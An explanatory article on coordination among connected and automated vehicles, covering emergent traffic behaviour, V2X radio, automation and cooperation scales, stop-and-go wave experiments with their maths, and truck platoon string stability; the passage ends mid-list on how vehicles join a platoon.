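# Coordination among networked vehicles and smart devices: group behaviour, trust, liability and human control

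## How separate machines come to act as a group

Networked vehicles and smart devices are machines that run their own software and exchange data with other machines or with a company's servers. They include cars that report a hazard to the traffic behind them, trucks that drive close together in a platoon, fleets of robotaxis, phones running navigation apps, and household heaters and chargers that respond to the state of the power grid. Engineers mostly design and test these machines one at a time, but on a road or a grid the machines affect one another. Enough of them together can produce a result that nobody programmed into any of them, such as smoother traffic or a blocked street.

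This is usually called emergent behaviour, a pattern in the whole group that is not written into any member's rules but arises from how the members interact. A path worn across a lawn is an everyday example. Each walker takes the easiest line, and trodden grass is easier to walk on than long grass, so after a few weeks there is a path that no walker set out to make. In *Distributed Control in Multi-vehicle Systems* (2013), Avery and Garcia similarly said that no single device in a group of cooperating vehicles needs to understand the overall objective. An engineer who knows the rules and the interactions can sometimes predict the pattern, or choose rules that produce it, so emergent behaviour is not necessarily surprising.

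### Central plans, negotiation and reaction

Groups of machines that look alike from the outside can work quite differently inside. In *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020) define coordination as decision-making that arranges vehicles' actions to reach a goal that no vehicle could reach as well, or at all, on its own. They classify coordination methods by how much of the decision each vehicle makes itself.

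Under a central plan, a single controller makes the decisions and the machines follow them. At a traffic light, for example, one controller decides who goes and the drivers obey. A plan is central if it has one decision-maker, wherever the computers are, so a controller that draws on dozens of cameras and a cloud service still counts.

Two drivers who meet on a single-track lane have to negotiate. One flashes the headlights, and the other backs into a passing place or stays put. Machines often negotiate by auction, in which each vehicle bids for what it needs and a fixed procedure picks the winner. Mariani and colleagues distinguish a freer form of negotiation, in which the members also work out the rules and even the goals as they go along, though some of their examples have not been built. Both forms produce proposals and replies that someone could record and read afterwards.

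At a crowded junction with no signals, drivers watch, guess what the others will do, and edge forward. Mariani and colleagues cite crossings in congested African and Asian cities as an example of coordination that already happens without any protocol. They call this kind "emergent", but "reactive" is the safer word because emergent patterns also appear in the other kinds. For example, an auction can keep a low bidder waiting indefinitely, even though none of its rules require that.

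Machines can also act at the same time without reacting to each other, because they run the same program. If a million phones fetch their updates at three in the morning, network traffic peaks at that hour. The simultaneous start follows directly from the rule in every phone, so strictly speaking it is not emergent. The effects that follow may well be emergent, as the downloads slow one another down, some fail, and the phones try again together. If the result is a breakdown, engineers call it a common-mode failure, meaning that many units fail at the same time because they share a rule, a service or a condition.

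Shared software differs from a central plan because the company that wrote it may have designed a rule for one machine in one situation, without ever considering ten thousand machines in that situation at once. A practical way to tell the kinds of coordination apart is to ask what would have to change for the group to behave differently. Traffic at a light changes if the timetable changes, and a negotiating group changes if the offers or the procedure change. A group of reacting drivers changes only if many drivers change their habits or someone alters the junction. An engineer can correct shared software in one place, but the correction has no effect until it reaches every copy.

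Mariani and colleagues also borrow two tests from computer science that apply however a group coordinates. Safety means that something bad never happens, for instance that two cars never collide. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, for instance that every car gets through a junction. If every car at the junction waits for every other car, the system is safe but fails the liveness test because no car ever crosses, and a designer who checks only for collisions will not notice the problem.

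### What a vehicle does alone

An automated vehicle is driven by software, with or without a person ready to take over. This definition doesn't require the vehicle to communicate with others. The US highway agency FHWA describes an automated driving system on its own as working through onboard sensing and computing.

The robotaxi company Waymo describes the sensors on its cars in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar scans the surroundings with laser light to capture their three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. Outside microphones often pick up a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads*, which covers an older generation of the equipment, gives a range of up to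 300 metres for lidar and more than 500 metres for cameras.

The onboard computer combines these readings with a stored, detailed map and plans a path. A separate onboard program checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and intervenes if the path violates them or risks a collision. Larger models can interpret signals such as a police officer's hand gestures, but they supply only hints because they are too slow for moment-to-moment control.

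Waymo's account describes its own product, but it shows how much a car can do without help from its neighbours. It also shows that such cars are only partly independent of one another. Waymo fits one driving system to different makes of car, updates the maps centrally, and is building towards a factory capacity of tens of thousands of units a year. Two of these cars are likely to respond in much the same way to the same unusual situation, even if they never exchange a message.

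A connected vehicle exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or a server, whether or not it drives itself. An old hatchback with a radio unit on the dashboard can be connected, while a driverless car could in principle work without a connection. Avery and Garcia consider the essential feature to be access to information that a completely separate entity has gathered and processed. Fitting a radio does not guarantee this access, because messages must also arrive and be valid. When they do, they can inform a vehicle about things its own sensors cannot detect, such as what is round a corner or behind a lorry, or that someone five cars ahead has just braked. The vehicle then depends on other people's equipment for that information.

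### Direct radio and the mobile network

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is the exchange of messages between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment, pedestrians' devices or the mobile network. Verizon, a mobile operator with a commercial interest in V2X, distinguishes direct V2X, in which devices transmit to one another in a radio band at 5.9 gigahertz, from networked V2X, which runs over an operator's licensed network.

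Direct radio needs no infrastructure. 5GAA's *C-V2X explained*, from an association of car and telecoms companies, says that it works without a SIM card or network assistance and gets its timing from navigation satellites. Its range is limited, and Iteris, a traffic-technology company, gives a figure of about 300 metres for one version. *Communication Technologies*, a set of student course notes by davidjosearaujo, says another version can reach up to a kilometre with a clear line of sight, but that buildings, trees and other cars obstruct the signal. The same notes put the delay at under 20 milliseconds.

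The network route works anywhere the operator has coverage, and a server along the way can combine reports from a whole city. But each message has to travel up to the network and back down, and the delay varies considerably with the load on the network and the distance to the server. Between a robotaxi and its remote staff, a one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds is ordinary. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues write that 5G has raised expectations of using the network route instead of direct radio, even for advanced services between vehicles.

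Whether such delays matter depends on the task. A car at 108 kilometres an hour moves 0.6 metres in 20 milliseconds and 4.5 metres in 150. If a warning took 150 milliseconds to go up and another 150 to come down, the car would travel 9 metres before receiving it. That delay is harmless for news of a closed road two kilometres away, but serious for a car closely following another that has just braked. The two routes therefore complement each other. Cars with both have been available in China since 2020, according to 5GAA (2025).

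Messages sent over the direct link are mostly very simple. The standard American status message is the basic safety message, which engineers also call a heartbeat. A vehicle broadcasts it about ten times a second to anyone in range. The US government data page *Multi-Modal Intelligent Traffic Signal Systems Basic Safety Message* states that every message carries the vehicle's position, heading, speed and acceleration, and that a second part carries optional data when an event calls for it. RF Essentials' glossary entry *Basic Safety Message (BSM)* also lists brake status. The basic part does not include the vehicle's destination or any request to others.

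Even so, heartbeats are enough to keep a group together. Avery and Garcia describe a convoy system from their employer, the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, in which every vehicle runs the same software. About 20 times a second, each vehicle uses the others' heartbeats to calculate the position, speed, heading and place in line of every member, itself included. It uses the results to identify which vehicle it is following and what gap to keep, and it can respond when a vehicle several places ahead reports that it is slowing. The convoy has no leader and no master list of its order, so losing a member is not catastrophic. Like other real systems, this one mixed kinds of coordination, since it also let vehicles send one another commands, for example to rearrange the line.

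### Levels of automation and classes of cooperation

Two official scales come up constantly in this field, and they measure different things. The scale for how much of the driving a machine does comes from SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021); SAE is a standards body for vehicle engineers. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts the levels in everyday language:

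- Level 0: the car gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking.
- Level 1: it steers or controls speed for long stretches, one or the other.
- Level 2: it does both at once, and the person must supervise constantly.
- Level 3: it drives under limited conditions, and the person must take over on request.
- Level 4: it drives under limited conditions and never requires the person to take over.
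- Level 5: it drives everywhere, in all conditions.

At Levels 0 to 2 of driving automation, the person is driving, even with both feet off the pedals, while from Level 3 up the system is driving. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* reported that Level 3 was available in select private cars and Level 4 in limited services, such as taxis in certain American cities, but that Level 5 was not on the market.

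The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can change level several times in a trip. It also describes what a person is supposed to do, which may differ from what they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road with Level 1 cruise control engaged is still the driver. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found that the scale fits poorly with what its users understand and need, though they thought a clearly better one would be hard to devise. The scale has a more basic problem for groups of vehicles, because it divides the work between one machine and one person and leaves out other vehicles.

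SAE's *J3216_202504 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) sets out a scale specifically for cooperation. The European project FAME reproduces the wording of the 2021 edition in its *CDA cooperation classes* (2024), which ranks four classes, A to D, by how much cooperation each involves. The European standards body ETSI (2024) uses the same four classes in its work on coordinating manoeuvres.

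Class A cooperation means sharing status, which FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) paraphrases as "Here I am, and here is what I see". Examples include the heartbeat message and a roadside unit that tells approaching cars about a pedestrian near a crossing. Class B cooperation means sharing intent. In an example from FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024), a car announces a planned lane change and a car in the next lane slows to leave room, although it is not required to. Ordinary cars and pedestrians with suitable devices can take part in both classes.

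In Class C, vehicles seek agreement. One vehicle may also propose what another should do, and the other may accept or refuse. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) warns that a participant may fail to follow the plan, and that everyone must drive competently regardless. In Class D, vehicles follow prescribed orders. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), the orders can come from a transport authority or a fleet's operations centre, and they do not depend on the receiver's willingness at the time, only on an earlier understanding that it will obey.

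The classes match the kinds of coordination fairly well. Sharing status and intent gives vehicles information to react to, seeking agreement is a form of negotiation, and prescribed orders carry out a central plan. The classes don't cover shared software, because cars running the same software can act in unison without exchanging messages. The cooperation classes are also independent of the levels of driving automation. A Level 4 taxi may operate without any cooperation, and SAE states that it does not mean to suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

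### Three questions for any group of machines

Group behaviour may come from a plan, a bargaining procedure, machines reacting to their neighbours, a common program, or some mixture of these. The cause has to be identified before remedies are discussed. Better radios will not help a fleet whose cars all misread a situation in the same way, and a software update to one maker's cars may do little about a pattern that arises from their interaction with other makers' cars.

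Predicting how a group will behave requires someone who has looked at the whole group, and there may be no such person where each company tests its own product. Stopping the group requires a point of control. Avery and Garcia argue that traffic under decentralised control will tolerate faults better, and even write that running it from a central server will fail. That seems too strong, since cities have long run junctions from central controllers. Decentralised control also has a drawback they do not dwell on, which is that a group able to carry on after losing any one member cannot be stopped by removing one.

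Responsibility for harm could fall on the owner, the person in the driver's seat, the maker of the vehicle, the supplier of the software, the network operator, the road authority, or whoever sent a false or late message. The SAE levels help with a single car because they define who was supposed to be driving. They help much less when every vehicle did what its designers intended and the harm came from how the vehicles' actions combined.

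## Smoothing traffic jams that have no cause: from a ring road to Interstate 24

Drivers on a busy motorway sometimes slow to a halt, creep forward and speed up again without passing an accident or roadworks. They have driven through a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow traffic that travels backwards along the road while the cars in it move forwards. Each car joins the band at the back and leaves at the front. The wave wastes fuel because every car that brakes for it has to accelerate again.

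For years researchers disagreed about whether such a jam could start without a cause. Some traffic engineers held that every jam has a bottleneck at its head, such as a merge or a hill, and that people miss it only when they don't look far enough down the road. Some physicists thought dense traffic was unstable in itself. Observing real motorways could hardly settle the matter, because there is always another junction further on that could be the cause.

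### Twenty-two cars on a circle

In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama of Nagoya University and his colleagues tested the idea with 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round. They asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 kilometres an hour, according to an Institute of Physics press release, *An accident?* (2008). Traffic flowed freely at first. Then small variations in speed built up from car to car until some drivers had to stop briefly, and the stoppage travelled round the track. The jam took roughly ten minutes to appear, as Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) reported in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*.

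That showed that a jam needs no bottleneck. To find out how crowded the road has to be, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, varied the number of identical cars from 10 to 40 on a larger, 314-metre circle inside a baseball stadium. Traffic stayed smooth with 25 cars or fewer, sometimes jammed with 28 to 30, and jammed with more than 30. In one run with 30 cars, the jam moved backwards at about 20 kilometres an hour, as jams usually do on real expressways.

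Traffic on the circle became unstable at 80 to 90 cars per kilometre, compared with about 25 on a Japanese expressway. Expressway traffic moves three times as fast, and Tadaki and colleagues argue that its drivers therefore need three times the space.

On the team's first day of testing, however, the student drivers were so cautious that the variation in speed did not increase with crowding, and the team left most of that day's runs out of the analysis. The omitted runs suggest that crowding isn't enough to cause a jam and that people also have to drive in a certain way, so they are informative even though dropping runs that show no effect would normally be a reason for suspicion. If driving style does matter, changing how some people drive might prevent the jam.

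### Why even traffic breaks up

The standard explanation uses the optimal velocity model, which reduces a driver to a single rule. For every gap h to the car in front, the driver has a preferred speed V(h), low for a short gap and high for a long one. A driver travelling at speed v accelerates at

a(V(h) − v)

where a is the driver's sensitivity, a measure of how briskly the driver corrects a wrong speed. If a is 1 per second, a driver who is going 2 metres per second too slowly accelerates at 2 metres per second squared.

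Suppose that traffic is flowing evenly, with every car at the same gap and at the preferred speed for that gap. Now let one car drift slightly back and forth around its proper place. Call its displacement y and the displacement of the car behind it x. The gap between them changes by y − x, so the follower's preferred speed changes by V′(y − x). V′ is the slope of V, meaning how much speed a driver gives up for each metre of gap lost. Putting this into the rule gives

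x″ + ax′ + aV′x = aV′y

where x′ and x″ are the follower's deviations in speed and acceleration. A weight on a damped spring obeys the same equation when someone shakes the other end of the spring. As with the weight, what matters is whether the follower swings more or less widely than the car it is following. If the leader swings at a frequency of ω radians per second, the follower's swing is larger by a factor of

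1 / √[(1 − ω²/aV′)² + (ω/V′)²]

Bando, Hasebe and colleagues, in *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, derive a more general version that includes the driver's reaction time. The factor exceeds 1 when the expression under the root is less than 1, and multiplying that out leaves

ω² < a(2V′ − a)

If V′ is less than a/2, the right-hand side is negative and no swing can grow. Above that limit, every sufficiently slow swing grows as it passes from car to car. *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008) shows by a different method that the same limit holds for cars on a ring, and *A statistical mechanics approach to macroscopic limits of car-following traffic dynamics* (2021) states it in the same symbols. The limit is slightly higher on a short ring, 0.51a for 22 cars, because the longest possible wave is one lap.

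If a = 1 per second, the limit is V′ = 0.5 per second, so traffic stays even as long as drivers want to go no more than half a metre per second slower for each metre of gap they lose. If drivers react more strongly, with V′ = 0.8, and one car speeds up and slows down over a cycle of about 12.6 seconds (ω = 0.5), each follower's speed swings 7.6% more than that of the car ahead. After 20 cars the swing is more than four times its original size. If drivers react less strongly, with V′ = 0.4, each follower's speed swings 23% less than that of the car ahead, and after 20 cars less than a hundredth of the disturbance remains. Engineers call a line of vehicles string stable if disturbances do not grow along it, a property that matters a great deal for truck platoons.

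These jams form when drivers respond strongly to changes in the gap ahead but take too long to reach their new speed. A driver who needs a second or two to slow down for a shrinking gap is still braking when the gap has begun to open again. The model produces jams even with a reaction time of zero, and Bando and colleagues found that adding a realistic delay of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds made little difference.

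They also fitted the model to observations on Japanese motorways, with a = 2 per second, which puts the limit at V′ = 1. The fitted slope peaks at 1.44 when cars are 25 metres apart, measured from the same point on each car. It exceeds the limit between about 18 and 32 metres, and waves form in that range. Sparser traffic is stable because drivers hardly react to a car so far ahead. In denser traffic, everyone is already crawling and small changes in the gap make little difference to the preferred speed, so the flow is stable there too.

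The calculation applies only to small disturbances, and real drivers differ from one another. Real roads also have merges and lane changes that set off waves. But the formula suggests two remedies, either of which a computer can provide: making drivers correct their speed faster, or making them respond less to small changes in the gap.

### One controlled car among twenty

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, recreated the Japanese ring on a 260-metre track with 21 cars. A computer controlled the speed of one car, while a person steered it. The team told the other drivers, who were University of Arizona employees, to follow the car ahead without falling behind and to catch up whenever a gap opened. These instructions kept the drivers from smoothing the traffic themselves, so that any improvement would be due to the controlled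 car, but they also tend to strengthen stop-and-go waves.

The controlled car used a rule called FollowerStopper, under which it drives at a target speed whenever the gap ahead is safe. If the car is not closing on the one in front, any gap over 6 metres is safe. As the gap shrinks from 6 to 5.25 metres, the commanded speed falls from the target to the speed of the car in front. It then falls to zero as the gap shrinks to 4.5 metres, and stays at zero for any smaller gap. All these distances grow with the closing speed. At a closing speed of 3 metres per second, for example, the car begins to slow at 15 metres and commands a full stop at 7.5.

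In the model, the car's V′ is zero as long as it has room. It lets the gap widen when the driver ahead speeds up and shrink when that driver brakes. The drivers behind it follow a car moving at a steady speed, so they have no changes in speed to amplify.

A wave appeared 79 seconds into the main run. The team switched the controller on 47 seconds later and then tried several target speeds.

| Phase of the run | Fuel, litres per 100 km | Heavy braking, events per car per km | Flow, cars per hour |
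|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wave | 18.8 | 1.66 | 1,809 |
| Wave, no control | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| Target 6.5 m/s | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| Target 7.0 m/s | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| Target 7.5 m/s | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| Target 8.0 m/s | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| Target 7.5 m/s again | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| Control off | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

The headline results compare the wave with the best phase, which lasted 55 seconds. In that phase, the whole ring used 42.5% less fuel and heavy braking fell by 98.6%. When the team returned to the same target speed a minute later, the fuel saving was 32%. This is still large, but the difference shows how much the figure depends on the period chosen.

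The choice of target speed mattered even more. At 7.5 metres per second, the car matched the average speed of the traffic almost exactly. At 8, it was slightly too fast, so it kept catching up with the car in front and slowing down, and the wave came back. The car could not work out the right speed itself, so an observer outside the ring supplied it.

Two further runs show how much that help mattered. In one, a trained human driver held a steady speed chosen by an observer, and fuel use fell by 22%. Steady driving at the right speed evidently accounts for most of the benefit, and automation makes it more exact. In the other, a different controller estimated the target speed from the car's own average speed over the previous 38 seconds. Fuel use fell by 28%, but a second wave formed while the controller was running, and traffic flow fell by 2.5%.

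Any driver who saw danger could steer out of the circle, and a coordinator would then sound an air horn to end the run.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES project tried the idea in ordinary rush-hour traffic, with 100 cars on a 14.5-kilometre stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The team's 2025 paper, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, describes the project's two-layer control system.

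The upper layer, the Speed Planner, was a central program that did the job of the observer at the ring. It combined live traffic data from outside suppliers with reports from the 100 cars, worked out where traffic was slowing, and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. The planner could therefore lower a car's target speed before the car's own sensors could detect the wave ahead. Mobile network delays matter little for such early adjustments.

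The lower layer ran in each car and overrode its factory-fitted adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. It used the car's stock sensors to adjust to nearby traffic while pursuing the target. On some models the team could command acceleration directly, but on others it could only change the cruise control's set speed, as a driver would with a button.

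The team used several kinds of local controller. Some followed explicit formulas. Others used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first part of the plan. A third group came from reinforcement learning, in which a program is trained in simulation to raise its score, in this case for saving fuel.

A learned controller's performance depends on the quality of the traffic waves it is trained on. The Berkeley thesis *From sim-to-real* describes an early attempt to train one on a simulated motorway in Los Angeles. Fuel economy improved sharply, but the simulated waves were very unrealistic. The remedy was to collect data at the site of the planned test and build a simpler simulator around it. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller for Interstate 24 developed from such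 recordings and from information about traffic further down the road. Its designers trained it as a single agent, so it learned to drive one car well but not to work in a team. Any coordination among cars with this controller had to come from the planner's targets and from the traffic itself.

Traffic density, the number of cars per kilometre of road, fell by 8% overall on the test stretch and by 52% at bottlenecks while congestion was forming, according to the project page *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*. Density falls when traffic speeds up, which is the intended result, but it also falls when fewer cars use the road, perhaps because navigation apps have routed them elsewhere.

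The fuel saving usually quoted is 12 to 16%. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, list it as the field result of Jang, Lichtle and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening*. The figure was estimated from vehicle movements using the project's own energy model, whereas Stern's team logged fuel use on the ring road through each car's diagnostic port. The same paper also lists a 35% saving for the learned controllers in simulations based on recorded Interstate 24 drives, so the field saving was less than half the simulated one.

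On the ring, Stern's team could also turn the controller off and watch the wave return within minutes. On Interstate 24, nobody can repeat the same morning with and without the hundred cars, and traffic differs a good deal from one morning to the next. The 12 to 16% is plausible, but much less secure than the ring result.

### How much fuel there is to save

Ji and colleagues asked how much less pollution real traffic would produce if someone smoothed out its waves. They ran no controlled cars and instead used data from 40 weekday mornings from May to July 2024, collected on a 4.2-mile stretch of Interstate 24 where 276 cameras on 40 poles cover every lane.

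They built maps of average speed from the camera data, with one value for every 4 seconds and every 32 metres of road. They then released a virtual car into the map every 4 seconds and let it move at the speed of the traffic around it, which produced more than 500,000 journeys. For each journey, they calculated the smoothest alternative that started and finished at the same places and times. The smoothed car could not get ahead of the original, since another vehicle would be in the way, or fall more than a set distance behind it. They ran both versions of each journey through MOVES, the US Environmental Protection Agency's emissions model.

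With a maximum extra gap of 0.1 mile, or about 160 metres, carbon dioxide from passenger cars fell by 9.8 to 14.1% on average, depending on the lane. Nitrogen oxides fell by 29 to 36%. The carbon dioxide reduction was roughly two to three times as large for heavy trucks, because bringing a heavy vehicle back up to speed takes so much energy.

These figures describe a potential benefit. They overstate it by assuming that each smoothed car has perfect knowledge of the traffic ahead, which no real car has. But because the calculation smooths one car at a time, it also leaves out any benefit to the vehicles behind, which was the point of the ring experiment.

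These savings are smaller than the 42.5% at the ring partly because the ring had far more waves per mile. One wave on a track of 230 to 260 metres works out at six or seven per mile, which Ji and colleagues put at roughly ten times the density on real roads. A car on the ring hardly gets clear of the wave before meeting it again, so removing the wave changes nearly all of its driving. The calculation method also matters. Their survey of earlier work lists a carbon dioxide saving of only 15% for the ring test, based on MOVES, although carbon dioxide and fuel should in principle fall by the same percentage.

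The hundred cars did not necessarily capture all the possible savings, even though the field result of 12 to 16% is similar to the potential of 10 to 14%. The two figures come from different energy models and different years, and the field test set no comparable cap on the gap. Together they suggest that savings on a real motorway are more likely to be around a tenth than near a half.

The daily potential varied widely around the average, from about 2.5% to 17.5%. It was lowest on a day when an incident had closed several lanes downstream. Smoother driving can ease a phantom jam, but it doesn't remove a queue caused by a closed lane. Smoothing most helped drivers who met one or two light waves and did very little for those in deep, slow congestion.

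### Other drivers and the empty space

To absorb a wave, a controlled car has to leave a gap in front of it, which gives drivers in the next lane a reason to move in. Earlier proposals needed a gap of up to 0.2 mile (about 320 metres), and even the 160 metres that Ji and colleagues allow would hold six more cars at a spacing of 25 metres. Each car that moves in uses up part of the gap, so the controlled car must slow down further to restore it or give up on smoothing. The newcomer may also make others brake, which can start a new wave. Behind the controlled car, impatient drivers may follow too closely. Ji and colleagues note that both cutting in and tailgating have occurred in field experiments. Cutting in could not have happened on the ring road, which had only one lane.

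If enough drivers fill the gaps that smoothing cars leave, the benefit disappears. This seems to be the most serious practical objection to smoothing traffic with cars, because these drivers have no part in the arrangement. They receive no messages from the planner and may not know it exists, and filling a gap is sensible by ordinary standards.

Stern and colleagues point out, however, that a driver who changes lanes also leaves a space behind, which can damp waves in the lane the driver has left. They also found that their best controller did not keep a large gap once the wave had gone, so other drivers may have only a short time to cut in. In the 2026 figures, an extra gap of just 0.02 mile (about 32 metres) still offers a saving of 6 to 11%, at least half of what a half-mile gap would bring. A designer can therefore get much of the benefit from a small gap that few drivers will bother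 to fill. But the calculation uses the size of the gap as a stand-in for other drivers' behaviour and does not simulate anyone cutting in, so only road tests can show how small the gap must be to discourage it.

### Speed-limit signs that learn together

Road authorities were smoothing traffic long before automated cars were available to do it. Many use variable speed limits, which appear on electronic signs above the road and drop when there is congestion ahead. A successful scheme may raise a road's capacity by about 5%, according to Stern and colleagues. Because the signs are fixed in place, waves can form between them, and adding more signs is expensive.

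Neighbouring signs also have to show similar limits. If one shows 70 miles an hour and the next shows 40, drivers will brake hard between them, which the scheme is meant to prevent. Engineers can write fixed rules for stepping the limits down, but on Interstate 24 they have tried controllers that learned how to set them. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes the project. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, designers train several controllers together, so that each learns to choose well given what its neighbours are likely to do. The program in the smoothing cars was instead trained as a single agent, and learned to handle traffic without other controllers to coordinate with.

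A learned controller may select a speed limit that the authority would never allow. The research that the project builds on includes a safeguard called invalid action masking, which removes forbidden options before the program chooses. The designers then know which speeds a sign can post, even if they cannot easily explain why the program chose a particular one.

The Speed Planner on the same road gave each car its own target speed, rather like a moving sign meant for that car alone. The car adopts the target and the traffic behind has to follow or overtake, whereas a roadside sign depends on thousands of drivers choosing to comply. Accountability is clearer with a roadside sign, though, because every driver can read the speed on it and the road authority is plainly responsible for it. Someone stuck behind a smoothing car sees only a driver who has left an oddly large gap.

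## Truck platoons and the control of following distance

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control, usually sharing data by radio. Truck platoons shorten the following distance with much the same equipment that the smoothing cars on Interstate 24 used to lengthen it by overriding their adaptive cruise control. Trucks are well suited to platooning because they spend whole days on the same motorways and burn much of their fuel pushing air aside. A truck close behind another has less air to push, and closer spacing also fits more vehicles onto the road.

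### From radar to radio

Adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the vehicle ahead with radar or lidar. The usual spacing rule is

gap = standstill distance + headway time × speed

In *Can Platoons Form on Their Own?*, Ghiro, Lo Cigno and colleagues simulate ordinary adaptive cruise control with a standstill distance of 2 metres and a headway time of 1.2 seconds. At these settings, a truck keeps a gap of 15 metres at 40 kilometres an hour and 29 metres at 80.

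Adaptive cruise control that relies on radar can't respond until the gap starts to change. The truck in front has to slow down, the radar has to detect the change, and the brakes of the truck behind have to build up pressure. Cooperative adaptive cruise control also sends the acceleration of the truck in front by radio, so the truck behind can start braking almost as soon as the one in front does.

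If two trucks travelling at 80 kilometres an hour (22.2 metres per second) brake equally hard but the second starts later, the gap between them shrinks by the distance the second truck covers during the delay. That is 11 metres for a delay of 0.5 seconds and 2.2 metres for a delay of 0.1 seconds. Lo Cigno and Segata, in *Cooperative Driving*, estimate that emergency braking on a motorway is still useful if it starts 200 to 400 milliseconds late, but not after 2 or 3 seconds. That is reasonable at ordinary following distances, but in a tight platoon the 8.9 metres covered in 400 milliseconds can be more than the whole gap.

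Radio links between trucks can't compensate for differences in braking ability. If the front truck slows from 80 km/h at 6 metres per second squared and a heavily loaded follower manages only 5, the follower needs another 8.2 metres to stop, even if both start braking at the same instant. A platoon with short gaps therefore has to account for how well each truck brakes.

The tightest platoons use no headway time and hold a fixed distance at any speed. In *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance*, Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann use "platoon" only for these, though most people also use it for cooperative cruise control. A vehicle following at a fixed distance normally needs messages from both the lead vehicle and the one directly ahead.

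| System | Information the follower uses | Gap at 40 km/h | Gap at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, 1.2 s | Own sensors | 15 m | 29 m |
| Cooperative cruise control, 0.3 s | Own sensors, radio from the vehicle ahead | 5 m | 9 m |
| Fixed distance | Own sensors, radio from the vehicle ahead and the leader | 5 m | 5 m |

The first two rows assume a standstill distance of 2 metres. The 0.3-second headway is the shortest demonstrated on the road with a mixture of real vehicles, according to *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026).

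### Why a long line is harder than a pair

A following rule that is safe for two trucks can fail for ten. A line of trucks is string stable only if the ratio of the follower's swing to the leader's is no greater than 1 at every frequency, for quick swings as well as slow ones. The same ratio decides whether jams form in the optimal velocity model.

Take an ideal follower that holds the spacing rule exactly, with headway time h. With y and x again standing for the displacements of the leader and the follower, the rule requires

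y − x = hx′

where x′ is the follower's deviation in speed. For a swing of frequency ω, the ratio is then

1 / √(1 + h²ω²)

This ratio is never more than 1. At a headway of 1.5 seconds, and with one swing every 12.6 seconds (ω = 0.5), each truck passes on 80% of the swing, so about a tenth of it remains after ten trucks. At 0.3 seconds, each truck passes on 99%, and nearly nine-tenths remains. With a fixed following distance, the headway h is zero and the ratio is exactly 1, which leaves no margin for a slow engine or a late message.

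If such imperfections raise the ratio to 1.1, the disturbance is 2.6 times as large after ten trucks. A change in speed of 2 kilometres an hour at the front becomes one of more than 5 at the back. This is an unwelcome emergent behaviour, since each truck only follows the one ahead.

The optimal velocity model of traffic jams gives a rough estimate of the headway a real vehicle needs without radio. Solving the spacing rule for speed gives a preferred speed that rises by 1/h for every metre of gap, where h is the headway in seconds. This rate is the model's V′, so its stability limit, V′ < a/2, becomes h > 2/a. A vehicle that corrects most of a speed error in half a second (a = 2) needs a headway of at least 1 second. Radio allows shorter headways. Massow and colleagues cite a result by Darbha and colleagues, from a somewhat different model, in which the shortest stable headway equals the longest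 lag in any vehicle's engine and brakes. If that lag is half a second and messages arrive instantly, the headway can be as short as 0.5 seconds.

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) describes more than 1,200 miles of driving in which production cars using adaptive cruise control followed a lead car through set changes of speed. All seven models tested amplified the lead car's changes in speed, so none was string stable. To check the result in an actual queue, the researchers also lined up seven identical cars of the most common model behind a lead car that slowed down. A column of cars on adaptive cruise control can therefore produce the same stop-and-go waves as a column of human drivers.

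Very short gaps require either sending more information down the line of vehicles or keeping the line short. Massow and colleagues kept the line short in their system for cars pulling away from traffic lights. They fitted their controller to production petrol and hybrid cars and kept gaps below 3 metres, with spacing errors of less than 20 centimetres during the start. Each car received messages only from the car directly ahead. They accepted that disturbances would grow along the line and limited the number of cars instead. Each car adds one to the count it receives from the car in front and passes the result back. When the count exceeds the maximum, that car switches to a time-based gap and begins a new platoon. This divides the queue into platoons without a leader or a list of members.

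### Joining and leaving

Ghiro and colleagues set out a full procedure for joining. A vehicle willing to platoon adds its lane, its acceptable range of speeds and the size of its platoon to the status messages it already broadcasts. A vehicle behind considers joining if

- it has received three such messages from the same vehicle within 3 seconds,
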